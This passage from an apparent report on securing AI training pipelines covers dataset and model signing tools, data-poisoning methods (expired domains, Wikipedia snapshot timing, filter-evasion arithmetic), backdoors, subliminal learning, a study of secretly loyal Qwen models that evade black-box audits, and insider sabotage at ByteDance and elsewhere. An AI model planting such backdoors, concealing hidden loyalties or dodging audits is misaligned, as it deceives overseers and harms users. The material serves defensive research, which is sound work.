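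The tool can hash any folder of files, so a company could probably use it to sign a dataset now. But the manifest lists files rather than documents, so a changed document inside a large file shows up only as one changed hash, as with a pointer in Git. The standard also reserves space for details such as the sources of a model's training data, but Maruseac and colleagues described this as future work. Without those details, a signed model can't be traced to the dataset it was trained on.

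Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that, before training, a developer publish a short commitment to the whole dataset, similar to a Merkle root. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the dataset without revealing anything about the other documents. This could help settle a copyright dispute, but it would not prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset.

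### "As attested by identity A"

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, has tried to set out what people should sign about a model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides the possible claims into three classes:

- **Integrity:** this model has this hash.
- **Provenance:** this model came from this process with these inputs.
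- **Property:** this model has some other property, such as a certain score on a test.

Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature connects the claim to A but does not prove that the claim is true. The recipient first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the recipient can trust A less.

That can work between companies, because a supplier that signs false claims will lose customers. It is weaker against a saboteur on staff, who may need only one false claim and plan to leave soon afterward.

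CoSAI also warns that a claim signed at the end of training differs from the same claim signed at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. It recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. NVIDIA describes only a signature just before publication, so a model that an insider had already altered would still get a valid signature. CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because the signature on a harmful model is evidence of who released it.

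The paper describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a developer signs finished models. At the second, each model's signature links to the signatures of the models and other components that the model was built from. At the third, developers add detailed attestations about how they made the model, and companies can automatically reject models that break their rules. NVIDIA's signatures are at the first level. Atlas, a research prototype, is an attempt at something closer to the third.

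### Atlas: a signed record for every stage

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel that makes a signed record at each stage of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. A small program runs alongside each stage. It hashes the inputs, checks them against a transparency log, monitors the work and hashes the outputs. Then it signs a record of the inputs, outputs and settings. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an investigator can trace a finished model back to its original data. The prototype stores the records in a modified version of Rekor.

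The signing key comes from secure hardware in the processor. This hardware isolates a program's memory from the rest of the computer and from its administrators, and can sign a statement about which software is running. This makes it much harder for a cloud company's administrator to alter a training program during a run and still get a valid record.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the 2018 language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8 percent, mostly because writing the records took time. Reusing the results of earlier checks and running others in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

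It is hard to estimate how much overhead this would add for a large model. A common version of BERT has 109 million parameters, while the largest model in the signing tests above has 405 billion. Large models also train mainly on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but the prototype's secure hardware is in the main processor. Atlas protects data as it moves between the two, but Spoczynski and colleagues say fuller coverage will require GPUs with similar security features.

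Atlas also assumes that the log's operators and the people who check the records are honest, that the hardware has no known flaws, and that organizations manage their keys well. It excludes physical attacks on the machines. These are large exceptions for an AI company worried about its own staff, some of whom manage the keys and have physical access to the servers. If someone with legitimate access feeds a poisoned dataset into the pipeline, Atlas will accurately record that the pipeline used it.

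### Sentry: checking data on the GPU

A model or dataset that passed a check when it was downloaded may have changed on disk since. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) therefore argues for checking it before every use, which requires much faster hashing. With ordinary tools, a model of 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds to hash. Sentry loads the model into the GPU's memory and hashes it there, many blocks in parallel.

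Datasets are harder because training programs usually shuffle the records and may mix several sources, while an ordinary hash depends on the order of the data. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which turns each record's hash into a list of numbers and adds the lists together, dropping anything that would carry over. For a one-digit example, suppose three records have the hashes 5, 9 and 4. They add up to 18 in any order, and Sentry keeps the 8. If somebody alters the second record and its hash becomes 2, the sum is 11 and Sentry keeps the 1. Sentry computes a separate total for each source and compares it with the total that the source signed.

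Hashing with Sentry was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets than hashing on an ordinary processor. When the program loaded records in small batches, authentication fell from 41 to 13 percent of data-processing time for an image dataset and from 76 to 5 percent for a text dataset. The signed records added 5 to 6.5 percent to the datasets' storage. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters.

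The drawback of this speed is that a dataset's total is complete only after every record has gone through the GPU. By the time Sentry finds a mismatch, the model has already trained on the altered record once, and the developer would have to throw away that part of the run. A sum is also easier to forge than an ordinary hash of the same length, because an attacker who can alter many records can look for a combination that adds up to the right total. A lattice hash therefore has to be much longer to be equally safe, but Sentry's is only 64 bytes, the length of a long ordinary hash.

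Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign the data are honest and that the attacker tampers with it afterward. If Ana's colleague poisons the dataset and then signs it, the poisoned version will pass Sentry's integrity check.

### Following one changed label

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows that an attacker may need to change only a few labels. Dahme trained a small model to recognize vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, after changing the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car". The model mistook 95.7 percent of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent because fewer than 3 percent of the recordings were of trucks. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training, so the attack would probably need more changes against a larger class.

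As a defense, Dahme used the root check described earlier. Each bottom hash in the Merkle tree covers a recording's identifier, label and files.

Now suppose a company combines such a tree with records like those in Atlas, and somebody changes the label on recording 4,117 from "truck" to "car". If they do it in storage after the company has signed the root, training stops. If they do it while preparing a new version of the dataset, the company signs the altered version and training goes ahead. The records might then look like this:

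| Record | Made from | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, version 7 | Dataset, version 6 | Labeling pipeline |
| General model | Dataset, version 7 | Training server |
| Model for one city | General model | Fine-tuning server |
| Published release | Model for one city | Company key |

Months later, the city complains that the model misses trucks. The investigators follow the records back from the release to version 7 of the dataset. They compare its tree with that of version 6 and find recording 4,117 in 14 steps. They then list each later version of the dataset that still has the wrong label, the models trained on any of those versions, and the models built from those models.

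The list will leave out any model that someone trained outside the recorded pipeline. It also shows only which models were exposed to the wrong label. A single label probably made no difference to any of them, but the company would have to retrain a model without it to find out.

The investigators also want to know who changed the label. The signature on version 7 belongs to the labeling pipeline, which a dozen people can use.

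### Whose identity the signature contains

The systems in this section put different identities into their signatures:

| System | Identity in the signature | Does it name an employee? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's catalog | NVIDIA | No |
| Kaggle experiment | The uploader's account | Only if the account belongs to one person |
| Atlas | Secure hardware in the pipeline | No |
| Sentry | The data or model provider, through Sigstore | Only if the provider uses a personal login |
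| OpenSSF tool with Sigstore | A developer's login or an automated process | Only with a personal login |

A company signature is usually enough for customers. They can use it to verify that the model they downloaded is the one NVIDIA released, and they don't need to know which engineer released it. But company and pipeline signatures don't meet condition 3, which requires a key bound to a real person, because their keys aren't bound to any individual employee.

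Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that logging signatures helps prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. Anyone watching the log may notice an unplanned release. But the log entry will name the company or its pipeline, so investigators will still have to identify the insider from other records, such as logins to the signing system. Google, which helped develop the tool, says that users can rely on the signatures only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An insider who controls that infrastructure can have it sign anything.

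A company could keep both kinds of identity. Ana would sign a request to change the dataset, and the pipeline would list the hash of her request among its inputs before signing the result. Customers would see only the company's signature, but investigators could follow the records back to Ana's. The company would also need signed records of changes to the pipeline's code, because a colleague who changed that code could make the pipeline do something Ana never requested.

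### Personal logins in a public log

If Ana signs through the public Sigstore service with a personal login, her email address goes into a public log called Rekor. This happens even if she has hidden the address on GitHub, as Sigstore warned in a post on privacy. The log's design prevents anyone from deleting the entry later. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a copy of Rekor that anyone can query like a database, which has made searching easier.

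For an AI company, such a log could reveal who works on which model and when a release is near. It would also give attackers a list of employees whose accounts are worth stealing. A company can avoid this by running a private log, and Red Hat sells software for this, with monitoring included. But then the company controls the record of its own staff's actions, and Ana can't ask an outsider to check it if she thinks an administrator has rewritten it. As a compromise, the company can keep the entries private and regularly send only the log's root, which reveals no names, to an outside witness.

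### Signatures that outlast their keys

Ana's certificate expires after ten minutes, but investigators can still use her signature long afterward if a trusted timestamp shows that she signed while the certificate was valid. The original Rekor supplied this timestamp. With the new version, the signing program gets it from a separate service, so a forger must corrupt both that service and the log to fake a date. Sigstore also periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one. It tells users to keep each inclusion proof with the file it covers so that they can verify old signatures without contacting the log.

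A broken signature scheme is more serious because an attacker may be able to work out private keys from public ones. The short-lived certificates limit the damage. If someone recovers the key that Ana used for ten minutes in March, they can make new signatures with it, but they also need a timestamp from those ten minutes. If a company key stays in use for years, a timestamp from any point in those years would work.

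The long-lived keys of the certification authority, the timestamp service and the log therefore need protection most. The Sigstore developer Hayden-IO proposes starting with the log by signing its roots twice, once with the current scheme and once with ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard. Anyone who forged a signature with a recovered key would still have to enter it in the log, where others could find it.

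Sigstore originally allowed little choice of signature scheme. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes two years of work on letting users and log operators choose among approved schemes, along with trial versions of ML-DSA and another post-quantum scheme. The new signatures are much larger. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) gives 3,309 bytes for a common version of ML-DSA, compared with about 70 for the scheme Sigstore normally uses. At that size, the signatures for a million changes would take up 3.3 gigabytes, which is very little compared with a training dataset but adds up for a public log shared by all users.

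The attack on HAWK in July 2026 showed why being able to switch is useful. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. An AI model, working with a researcher at Anthropic, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended security. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

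Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real records were at risk. A company that had signed its dataset changes with HAWK-256 would have had to re-timestamp them all before anyone else could use the attack. Any signature the company missed would have become weak evidence against the employee named in it.

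## What AI developers are advised to record about data and training

Most of the signing tools for AI identify a company, an account or a pipeline, but *AI Data Security* (May 2025) advises organizations to sign the original version of each dataset and to have any later revision "signed by the person who made the change". The guidance comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

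The advice covers data for every stage of training, including the human ratings that developers use to refine a model's answers. The agencies encourage organizations to use a trusted certificate authority and signature schemes that can resist quantum computers. They also recommend a signed database with an append-only ledger of data changes, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. Every lasting edit, even cropping an image, gets a new entry. When a training run opens the database, the organization checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organization stops the run and audits the whole database.

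The agencies' advice covers the first three of the five conditions. The ledger helps keep the record complete, anyone can check the signatures, and the certificates connect keys to people. The agencies do not explain how those people should protect their signing keys so that no one else can use them, and they do not ask for a second person's approval. They also do not say who "made" a change when a script crops a million images, which could be the engineer who started the script or the colleague who wrote it. A company would have to decide this in advance to know whose key to use for the signature.

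The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work, such as defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) applies more directly to AI developers but is less demanding. A developer that follows it keeps an audit trail for its models, datasets and prompts, publishes hashes of any model components it shares, and documents how it obtained public training data. The code also recommends logging changes to system prompts. Such a log is useful because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger phrase for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until that phrase appears.

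The UK code does not call for individuals to sign their changes. Neither does ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, the European standard that carried forward the code's provisions in December 2025. A company could meet both with an audit trail in which the name beside each change is ordinary text.

### Data that strangers wrote

A signature on a revision identifies someone inside the organization, but much training data comes from the web, where an attacker can alter it before anyone signs it. The NSA describes two cheap ways to do this.

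The first attack exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies of the files, such as the image collection LAION-2B. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different content to people who later download the dataset. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it cost as little as $60. To prevent this, whoever compiles the list can publish a hash of each file, and users can discard any file that doesn't match its hash.

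The second attack exploits Wikipedia, which releases a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before the snapshot gets the edit into the dataset, even if a volunteer reverses it an hour later. NSA cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. Hashes do not help, because the official hash will match the poisoned page.

Ordinary web crawls are even harder to protect, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare them with. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They also advise organizations not to use crawled data they can't vet. Developers of large language models can hardly follow this advice, because they depend on crawled data.

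The attacker doesn't need a signing key in any of these cases. If Ana imports the data, her signature shows who brought it into the company and when. To trace it further, investigators need to know where each document came from, so the UK government recommends recording the web address and the time of download. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users bypass its safety rules. A signature from one of DeepSeek's engineers could not have identified Pliny, but a record of web addresses could have led investigators to the repositories.

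Later stages of training mostly use private data, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that an attacker would usually need inside access to poison it. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly, and an insider can study the filters before writing anything. Individual signatures are likely to be most useful at these stages, because the people who can change the data are employees and contractors, and the company can issue them keys.

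### Why reading the data is not enough

Developers need to know where their data came from partly because they can't count on finding every poisoned document by reading the data, as the experiment with 250 documents shows. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Anthropic researchers ran it on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By a common rule of thumb, a developer trains a model on 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. The largest model would then need about 22 times as much data as the smallest, so the same 250 documents would make up a share about 22 times smaller.

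Banerjee and Aarne work out what this could mean for a company that filters its data. They assume a model with 5 trillion parameters, similar to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text:

```
Training data     5 trillion x 20               = 100 trillion tokens
Poison needed     250 documents x 1,150 tokens  = 287,500 tokens
Poison to plant   287,500 x 1,000               = 287.5 million tokens
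Share of data     287.5 million / 100 trillion  = 0.00029 percent
```

The third line multiplies by 1,000 because the filter misses one poisoned token in a thousand. To get 250 documents into training, the attacker has to plant 250,000, which someone can easily do by generating them with a language model. If the filter catches only 99 percent, 25,000 documents are enough. An insider who can add documents after the filter has run needs only 250.

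The calculation assumes that the filter never discards clean text. If it wrongly discarded 1 percent of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good data, and only about one discarded token in 3,500 would be poisoned. Staff searching the discarded text for signs of an attack would find mostly false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow, which may not hold for a model almost 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. It also relies on a filter's average performance of 99.9 percent, but an attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that it nearly always misses.

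Some harmful data contains nothing a filter could detect. In an inductive backdoor, a model learns both the trigger and the bad behavior by generalizing from examples that contain neither. In subliminal learning, a model with a certain trait generates text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait. This happens only if both models came from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either attack in the data.

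Developers are advised to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, so they can be careful with text from a model closely related to the one they are training. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits of a related model from text that looks harmless, so the record of where the text came from may be the only sign of a problem.

Records also help after data has been poisoned. The UK government expects that developers will discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". When someone reports a poisoned website, a developer with a list of addresses and download times can check whether it downloaded the site while it was poisoned. Without the list, it has to search its data for the poisoned text, which the attacker may have varied from page to page.

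### Secretly loyal models and their training data

A hidden behavior can be just as hard to find in the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave the open model Qwen-2.5 a secret loyalty, a concealed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. They used three sizes of the model, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The model encouraged a user to commit violence or sabotage if the user held extreme views and acting on them would help a certain politician. Otherwise it behaved normally.

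To make the loyalty this specific, they included training conversations in which the model refused because the user lacked such views or the politician was someone else. In tests, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it, at most 2.5 percent of those with the wrong kind of user, and at most 1 percent of those with the wrong politician.

They then audited the models with black-box methods, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The auditors found nothing with five methods, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it, until they knew which politician to ask about. Knowing what kind of user triggered the behavior did not help. With the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also failed to distinguish the loyal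 models from ordinary ones.

Lamerton and Roger next diluted the poison with ordinary conversations until it made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the training data. They kept the model's exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 in total, so the experiment tested the effect of dilution rather than of less exposure. At all three levels, the loyalty appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it. The five black-box methods again found nothing without the politician's name.

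Checking the training data worked better. A language model read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning each one was. The highest-rated conversations included poisoned ones even at the lowest level of poisoning, though there were more false alarms as poisoned conversations became rarer.

An auditor who has only the model can't do this check, which is a good reason to keep the training data. But the poisoned conversations were easy to recognize, because they openly encouraged violence, and they were fairly common. At 3.125 percent, a sample of 100 conversations contains about three poisoned ones. At the 0.00029 percent in the filter calculation, an auditor would have to sample about a million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. After the filter has removed all but 250 of the poisoned documents, the auditor would have to sample about a billion.

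Signed changes can greatly narrow the search if investigators have a suspect. For example, if they learn that someone stole a colleague's key in March, they can list every document added with that key since then. Even a few thousand documents are few enough to read closely.

### Recording a training run

To help with such an investigation, Banerjee and Aarne propose that companies keep datasets in write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite, with copies in several locations. They also propose logging every filter and other transformation applied to the data. If poisoned documents appear in the final dataset but not in the original download, the log shows which steps ran in between. These records would accompany the two-person approval described earlier, which they call multi-party authorization.

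An insider might weaken the filter instead of changing the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing for this by planting harmful samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. The samples have to stay secret, because an insider who knew them could make the filter catch those and little else.

Developers are advised to sign each model checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, along with its data sources, settings and test results. This protects against a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained separately. Developers are also advised to have someone independent check before release that the model matches an approved checkpoint, and to log who approved the release, what tests the company ran and how the model should behave.

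Banerjee and Aarne's most demanding proposal is to record every step of training. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of data and calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. A component called the optimizer then makes the adjustments, using running averages of earlier gradients. A full record would include the batch, the gradient, the optimizer's state, the settings, the random seeds and the model's weights before and after. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this would probably create major storage problems, but they don't estimate how much storage it would require.

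For a rough estimate, suppose the same model has 5 trillion parameters and each step uses 100 million tokens, so that the 100 trillion tokens take a million steps. Weights and gradients typically take 2 bytes each per parameter, and a common optimizer keeps two 4-byte averages for each parameter. The weights after one step are the weights before the next, so the company needs to store them only once.

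| Record | One step | Million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 terabytes | 10 million terabytes |
| Gradients | 10 terabytes | 10 million terabytes |
| Optimizer state | 40 terabytes | 40 million terabytes |
| Training data, at 4 bytes per token | 0.4 gigabytes | 400 terabytes |
| One hash of the weights | 32 bytes | 32 megabytes |

The total is about 60 million terabytes, enough to fill two million 30-terabyte hard drives, not counting backups. If the run lasts 100 days, the company has to write 7 terabytes every second. Smaller batches would mean more steps and more storage.

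Nearly all of this comes from the model's changing state. The complete training data, in the exact order used, takes up less space than seven steps of full records. A company could keep all the data and save the weights and optimizer state only once every thousand steps. That would take about 50,000 terabytes, or fewer than 1,700 drives, which is affordable for a company that can train such a model. To investigate a suspicious stretch, it could rerun training from the last checkpoint before it.

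### Why there is no reference hash during training

Repeating the steps usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights, which limits its value as a check. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of the calculations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. In a large training run, thousands of chips combine their results, often in an order that depends on which finishes first.

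A difference in the last digit of one weight changes the entire hash. An auditor who repeats a training step and gets a different hash therefore can't tell whether the cause was rounding or sabotage. The auditor could accept weights that are close to the originals, but a saboteur might then be able to hide a small change within the permitted difference.

A finished model is much easier to check than one still in training, because its weights no longer change and the approved hash stays valid. Each training step changes the weights, and nobody knows the correct hash for step 5,001 until a computer has run that step. If only the computers under suspicion have run it, investigators have no independent hash to compare with. Signing a hash at every step would still show whether someone altered the weights between steps, but not whether the computers ran each step correctly.

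Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that others can repeat exactly. Among existing tools, Atlas can attest which program ran and Sentry can check the data going in, but neither recalculates the updates. Crude tampering is easier to catch because random changes to the weights cause a sudden rise in the model's errors, but a careful attacker would avoid causing such a rise.

### Davidson's three plans

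In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson describes three levels of protection that an AI company might have against secret loyalties:

| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits trained models for hidden behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
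| Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

In a rough research note in January 2026, Davidson guessed, without a survey, that Plan C described the leading AI companies at the time. If the guess is right, an attacker may not need to poison any data. It would probably be easier to train a secretly loyal copy of a model and swap it for the one in use, since the copy would never go through an audit.

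NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog, and Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts. But an outsider can't tell from a published prompt whether the company is using it or who last edited it. Neither practice shows whether a company tracks its training data as Plan A requires.

Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering work. He also warns that they may need to start building the systems well in advance. This warning seems more important than the forecast, because a company can't later create a trustworthy record of data it has already used. Any model trained before the systems are in place will have gaps in its history, and if it generates training data for later models, those gaps will affect them too.

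Even Plan A protects only integrity, which doesn't require recording anyone's name. To find out who added a document, the company would also need the individual signatures that NSA recommends.

### Whether the obstacle is research or implementation

Banerjee has argued that most security measures against secret loyalties need little new research and that the main obstacle is implementing them. Banerjee and Aarne are more cautious in their joint report, which lists several unsolved problems, including how to verify a model during training, how to store its history at scale and how to detect disguised poisoned data. They also say that many of their proposals would slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

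Each view is right about some of the measures. Existing tools let developers sign each change to a dataset, log the transformations and require a second person's approval, and the storage estimate suggests that they can afford to keep the training data. Independent verification of each training step still needs research. The difficulty also depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think that known engineering practices can handle ordinary attackers, but that protecting a large training cluster against the most capable governments will take fundamental advances.

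Even the existing tools take up people's time. If a company makes 200 changes to its training data each day and a second person spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is enough work for about four full-time reviewers. The people who made the changes also have to wait for approval. A company in a hurry may let reviewers approve changes they haven't read. The log would then contain two valid signatures for each change, but the second would be weak evidence that anyone had reviewed it.

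Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing work on the filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse, because people who can't see each other's work find it harder to improve them. It would also concentrate power in the few people who know how all the parts fit together.

### Executives who can override the controls

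Some of those people may be senior executives, who could also have the most to gain from a secretly loyal model. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a chief executive could use such a model to influence politics or public debate, or deploy AI agents that serve the executive's interests. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as warnings about concentrated power without accountability.

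An executive who can override security controls may be able to get around a signing system without forging anything. The executive could describe unusual access as a business need, order the security team to exempt a project from the rules, or tell Ana to make a change. In the last case, the audit trail would correctly show Ana's signature but not the executive's name.

To make such orders traceable, a company could require anyone who requests a sensitive change to sign the request. It could also record every override as a separate signed entry in a log and give an outside witness a copy of the log's root hash. Two-person approval offers less protection if the second person reports to the executive who wants the change, so the approver would need to be someone the executive can't easily dismiss, such as a member of an independent oversight body.

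Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data, pipelines and weights, and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's. Colleagues may wonder why a chief executive suddenly asks for access to a training dataset, but an engineer who edits that dataset every day can make another change without raising suspicion.

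## Insiders at AI companies: ByteDance in 2024 and xAI in 2025

An employee who works on a system can damage it without breaking in. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training. In 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, twice reported that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization. No public evidence suggests that either company used actor signatures at the time.

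### What ByteDance announced and what it denied

In October 2024, posts spread on Chinese social media about a ByteDance intern who had sabotaged model training because of a grievance over computing resources. They said the sabotage had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. An anonymous audio recording about the affair appeared on GitHub. According to it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, a second GitHub page called it a fake the same day.

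ByteDance responded with a public statement on October 19. Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training. The intern worked in the team that develops ByteDance's advertising technology. ByteDance said the interference had affected only a research project, not its commercial products or large language models, and called the reports of huge losses exaggerated.

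An internal memo of November 5 alleged that the intern, unhappy with how the team shared out resources, had tampered with code between June and July 2024. ByteDance then sued in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The claim was far below the rumored losses. Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company said it sued because the intern had refused to acknowledge how serious the matter was.

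### Three accounts of the same summer

The intern denied the accusation in 2024 and blamed another intern for the training failures, according to the Chinese business outlet Z Finance (2026). In a podcast interview in October 2026, he admitted interfering with a colleague's work but disputed most of what people had said about it. On the same day, former colleagues published a long document giving their own version. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reported that five of them gave their names, including lead authors from both of the projects they say the intern sabotaged.

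| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | The intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June to July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 | About five times in ten days |
| Whose work | One research project | A small research project, then a large video-generation project | One other intern's |
| How | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Altered code and data so that training failed or went wrong | Used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze jobs |

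The intern said he acted because the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and the team's leader had done nothing about it. He rejected the word "poisoning", as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews, and said he had never been short of GPUs himself. The outlet 字母榜 (2026) compared his account with those of ByteDance and the colleagues and concluded that many points remained in doubt.

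The colleagues' document also has the fullest public explanation of how the team discovered the interference. According to a summary by 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, training runs for the video project kept failing from May to July 2024. The failures were irregular and often involved only a few of the many machines, so the team could not tell whether the cause was the hardware, the data, the settings or its own code. Engineers reran jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. When a run recovered after a fix, they did not know whether they had solved the problem. The intern attended the meetings where they discussed the failures.

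On July 30 the team discovered by chance that someone had edited part of PyTorch, a standard library for training models, in the copy installed on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only its owners and the intern had logged in. According to Z Finance, the intern told his manager that he had logged in only to study the code. The next day, colleagues found files in his personal directory that they believed were meant to disrupt training.

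This account comes from people who say he sabotaged their work, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the login records or files. 凤凰网科技 checked the backgrounds of three of the named witnesses and found that they matched the document, which makes it more credible but does not show what happened on the machines.

### The ruling and the appeal

The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's demands for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a report by Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, that he also had to forfeit all his wages. The intern said the 500,000 yuan equaled three years of internship pay plus some of the company's legal costs. If so, the wages are probably part of that sum and not a further penalty. He called the award fair. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still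 pending in October 2026.

The press reports do not give the court's reasons, so it is unclear whether the larger claim failed because ByteDance could not prove who caused each failure, or for a legal reason that better records would not have changed.

### What signatures would have changed at ByteDance

If the colleagues are right, the first of the five conditions, a complete record, would have been the hardest to meet. The altered code was in a library installed on a machine, outside the team's Git repository, so the person who edited it never needed to make a commit. A rule that everyone sign their commits would not have covered that edit.

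ByteDance could have detected such edits by keeping a signed list of the hashes of all approved software and checking each machine against it before every run. An edited file would have failed the check the first time a job started on that machine, and the team would have known within minutes that the problem was tampering, not faulty hardware. By the colleagues' account, finding that out took the team from May to the end of July. The check would have to run from outside the machine, because anyone who can edit PyTorch on a machine can probably also edit a checking program there.

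A saboteur is unlikely to sign the edit, so the second condition, a valid signature, would help mainly by elimination. If every legitimate edit has a signature, investigators can concentrate on the unsigned one. They would then need login records to find its author, as the ByteDance team did.

If the intern's version is right, signed files would have been even less useful, because a command that stops someone's job need not change any file. The company would have needed a log of who stopped which job and when. The team could then have checked both his claim of about five interventions and his complaint that the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs.

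The third condition, a key bound to a real person, was probably the easiest to meet, since a company normally knows which intern has which account. The fourth, sole use, is less certain. The login records implicated the intern only if none of the machine's owners had made the edit and nobody else had used his account. The files in his directory also implicated him, but anyone with permission to write there could have planted them. A signing key in a hardware device that requires a touch would have made the evidence harder to dispute.

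His admission in 2026 removed most of the doubt about sole use, but only for the interventions he admits. It also partly settles the fifth condition, what he knew, because he says he meant to stop the other intern's jobs. How often he interfered, when he started and whose work he interfered with are still in dispute. A complete signed record is well suited to resolving such questions.

### An engineer in Beijing who deleted 89 terabytes

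Another Chinese case from 2024 ended in the criminal conviction of an engineer in Beijing who had deleted an AI department's data and models. Prosecutors made the case public in 2026. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case of damaging an AI model.

The engineer worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In July and August 2024, the company told his department three times to move its files from one server cluster to another, after which the department would lose access to the old one. He confirmed that he had read the notices. On September 3, he logged in to the old cluster with his old password, which still worked, but did not find his department's files. He then tried to list the AI games department's files. When the system did not respond promptly, he used the highest administrator privileges to order it to delete everything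 in the directory, and then went home.

The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). By then it had erased 89 terabytes, including years of training material and the company's models for generating 3D objects from text. That is about 5.2 terabytes an hour, so an alarm after the first hour could have saved more than 90 percent of the data.

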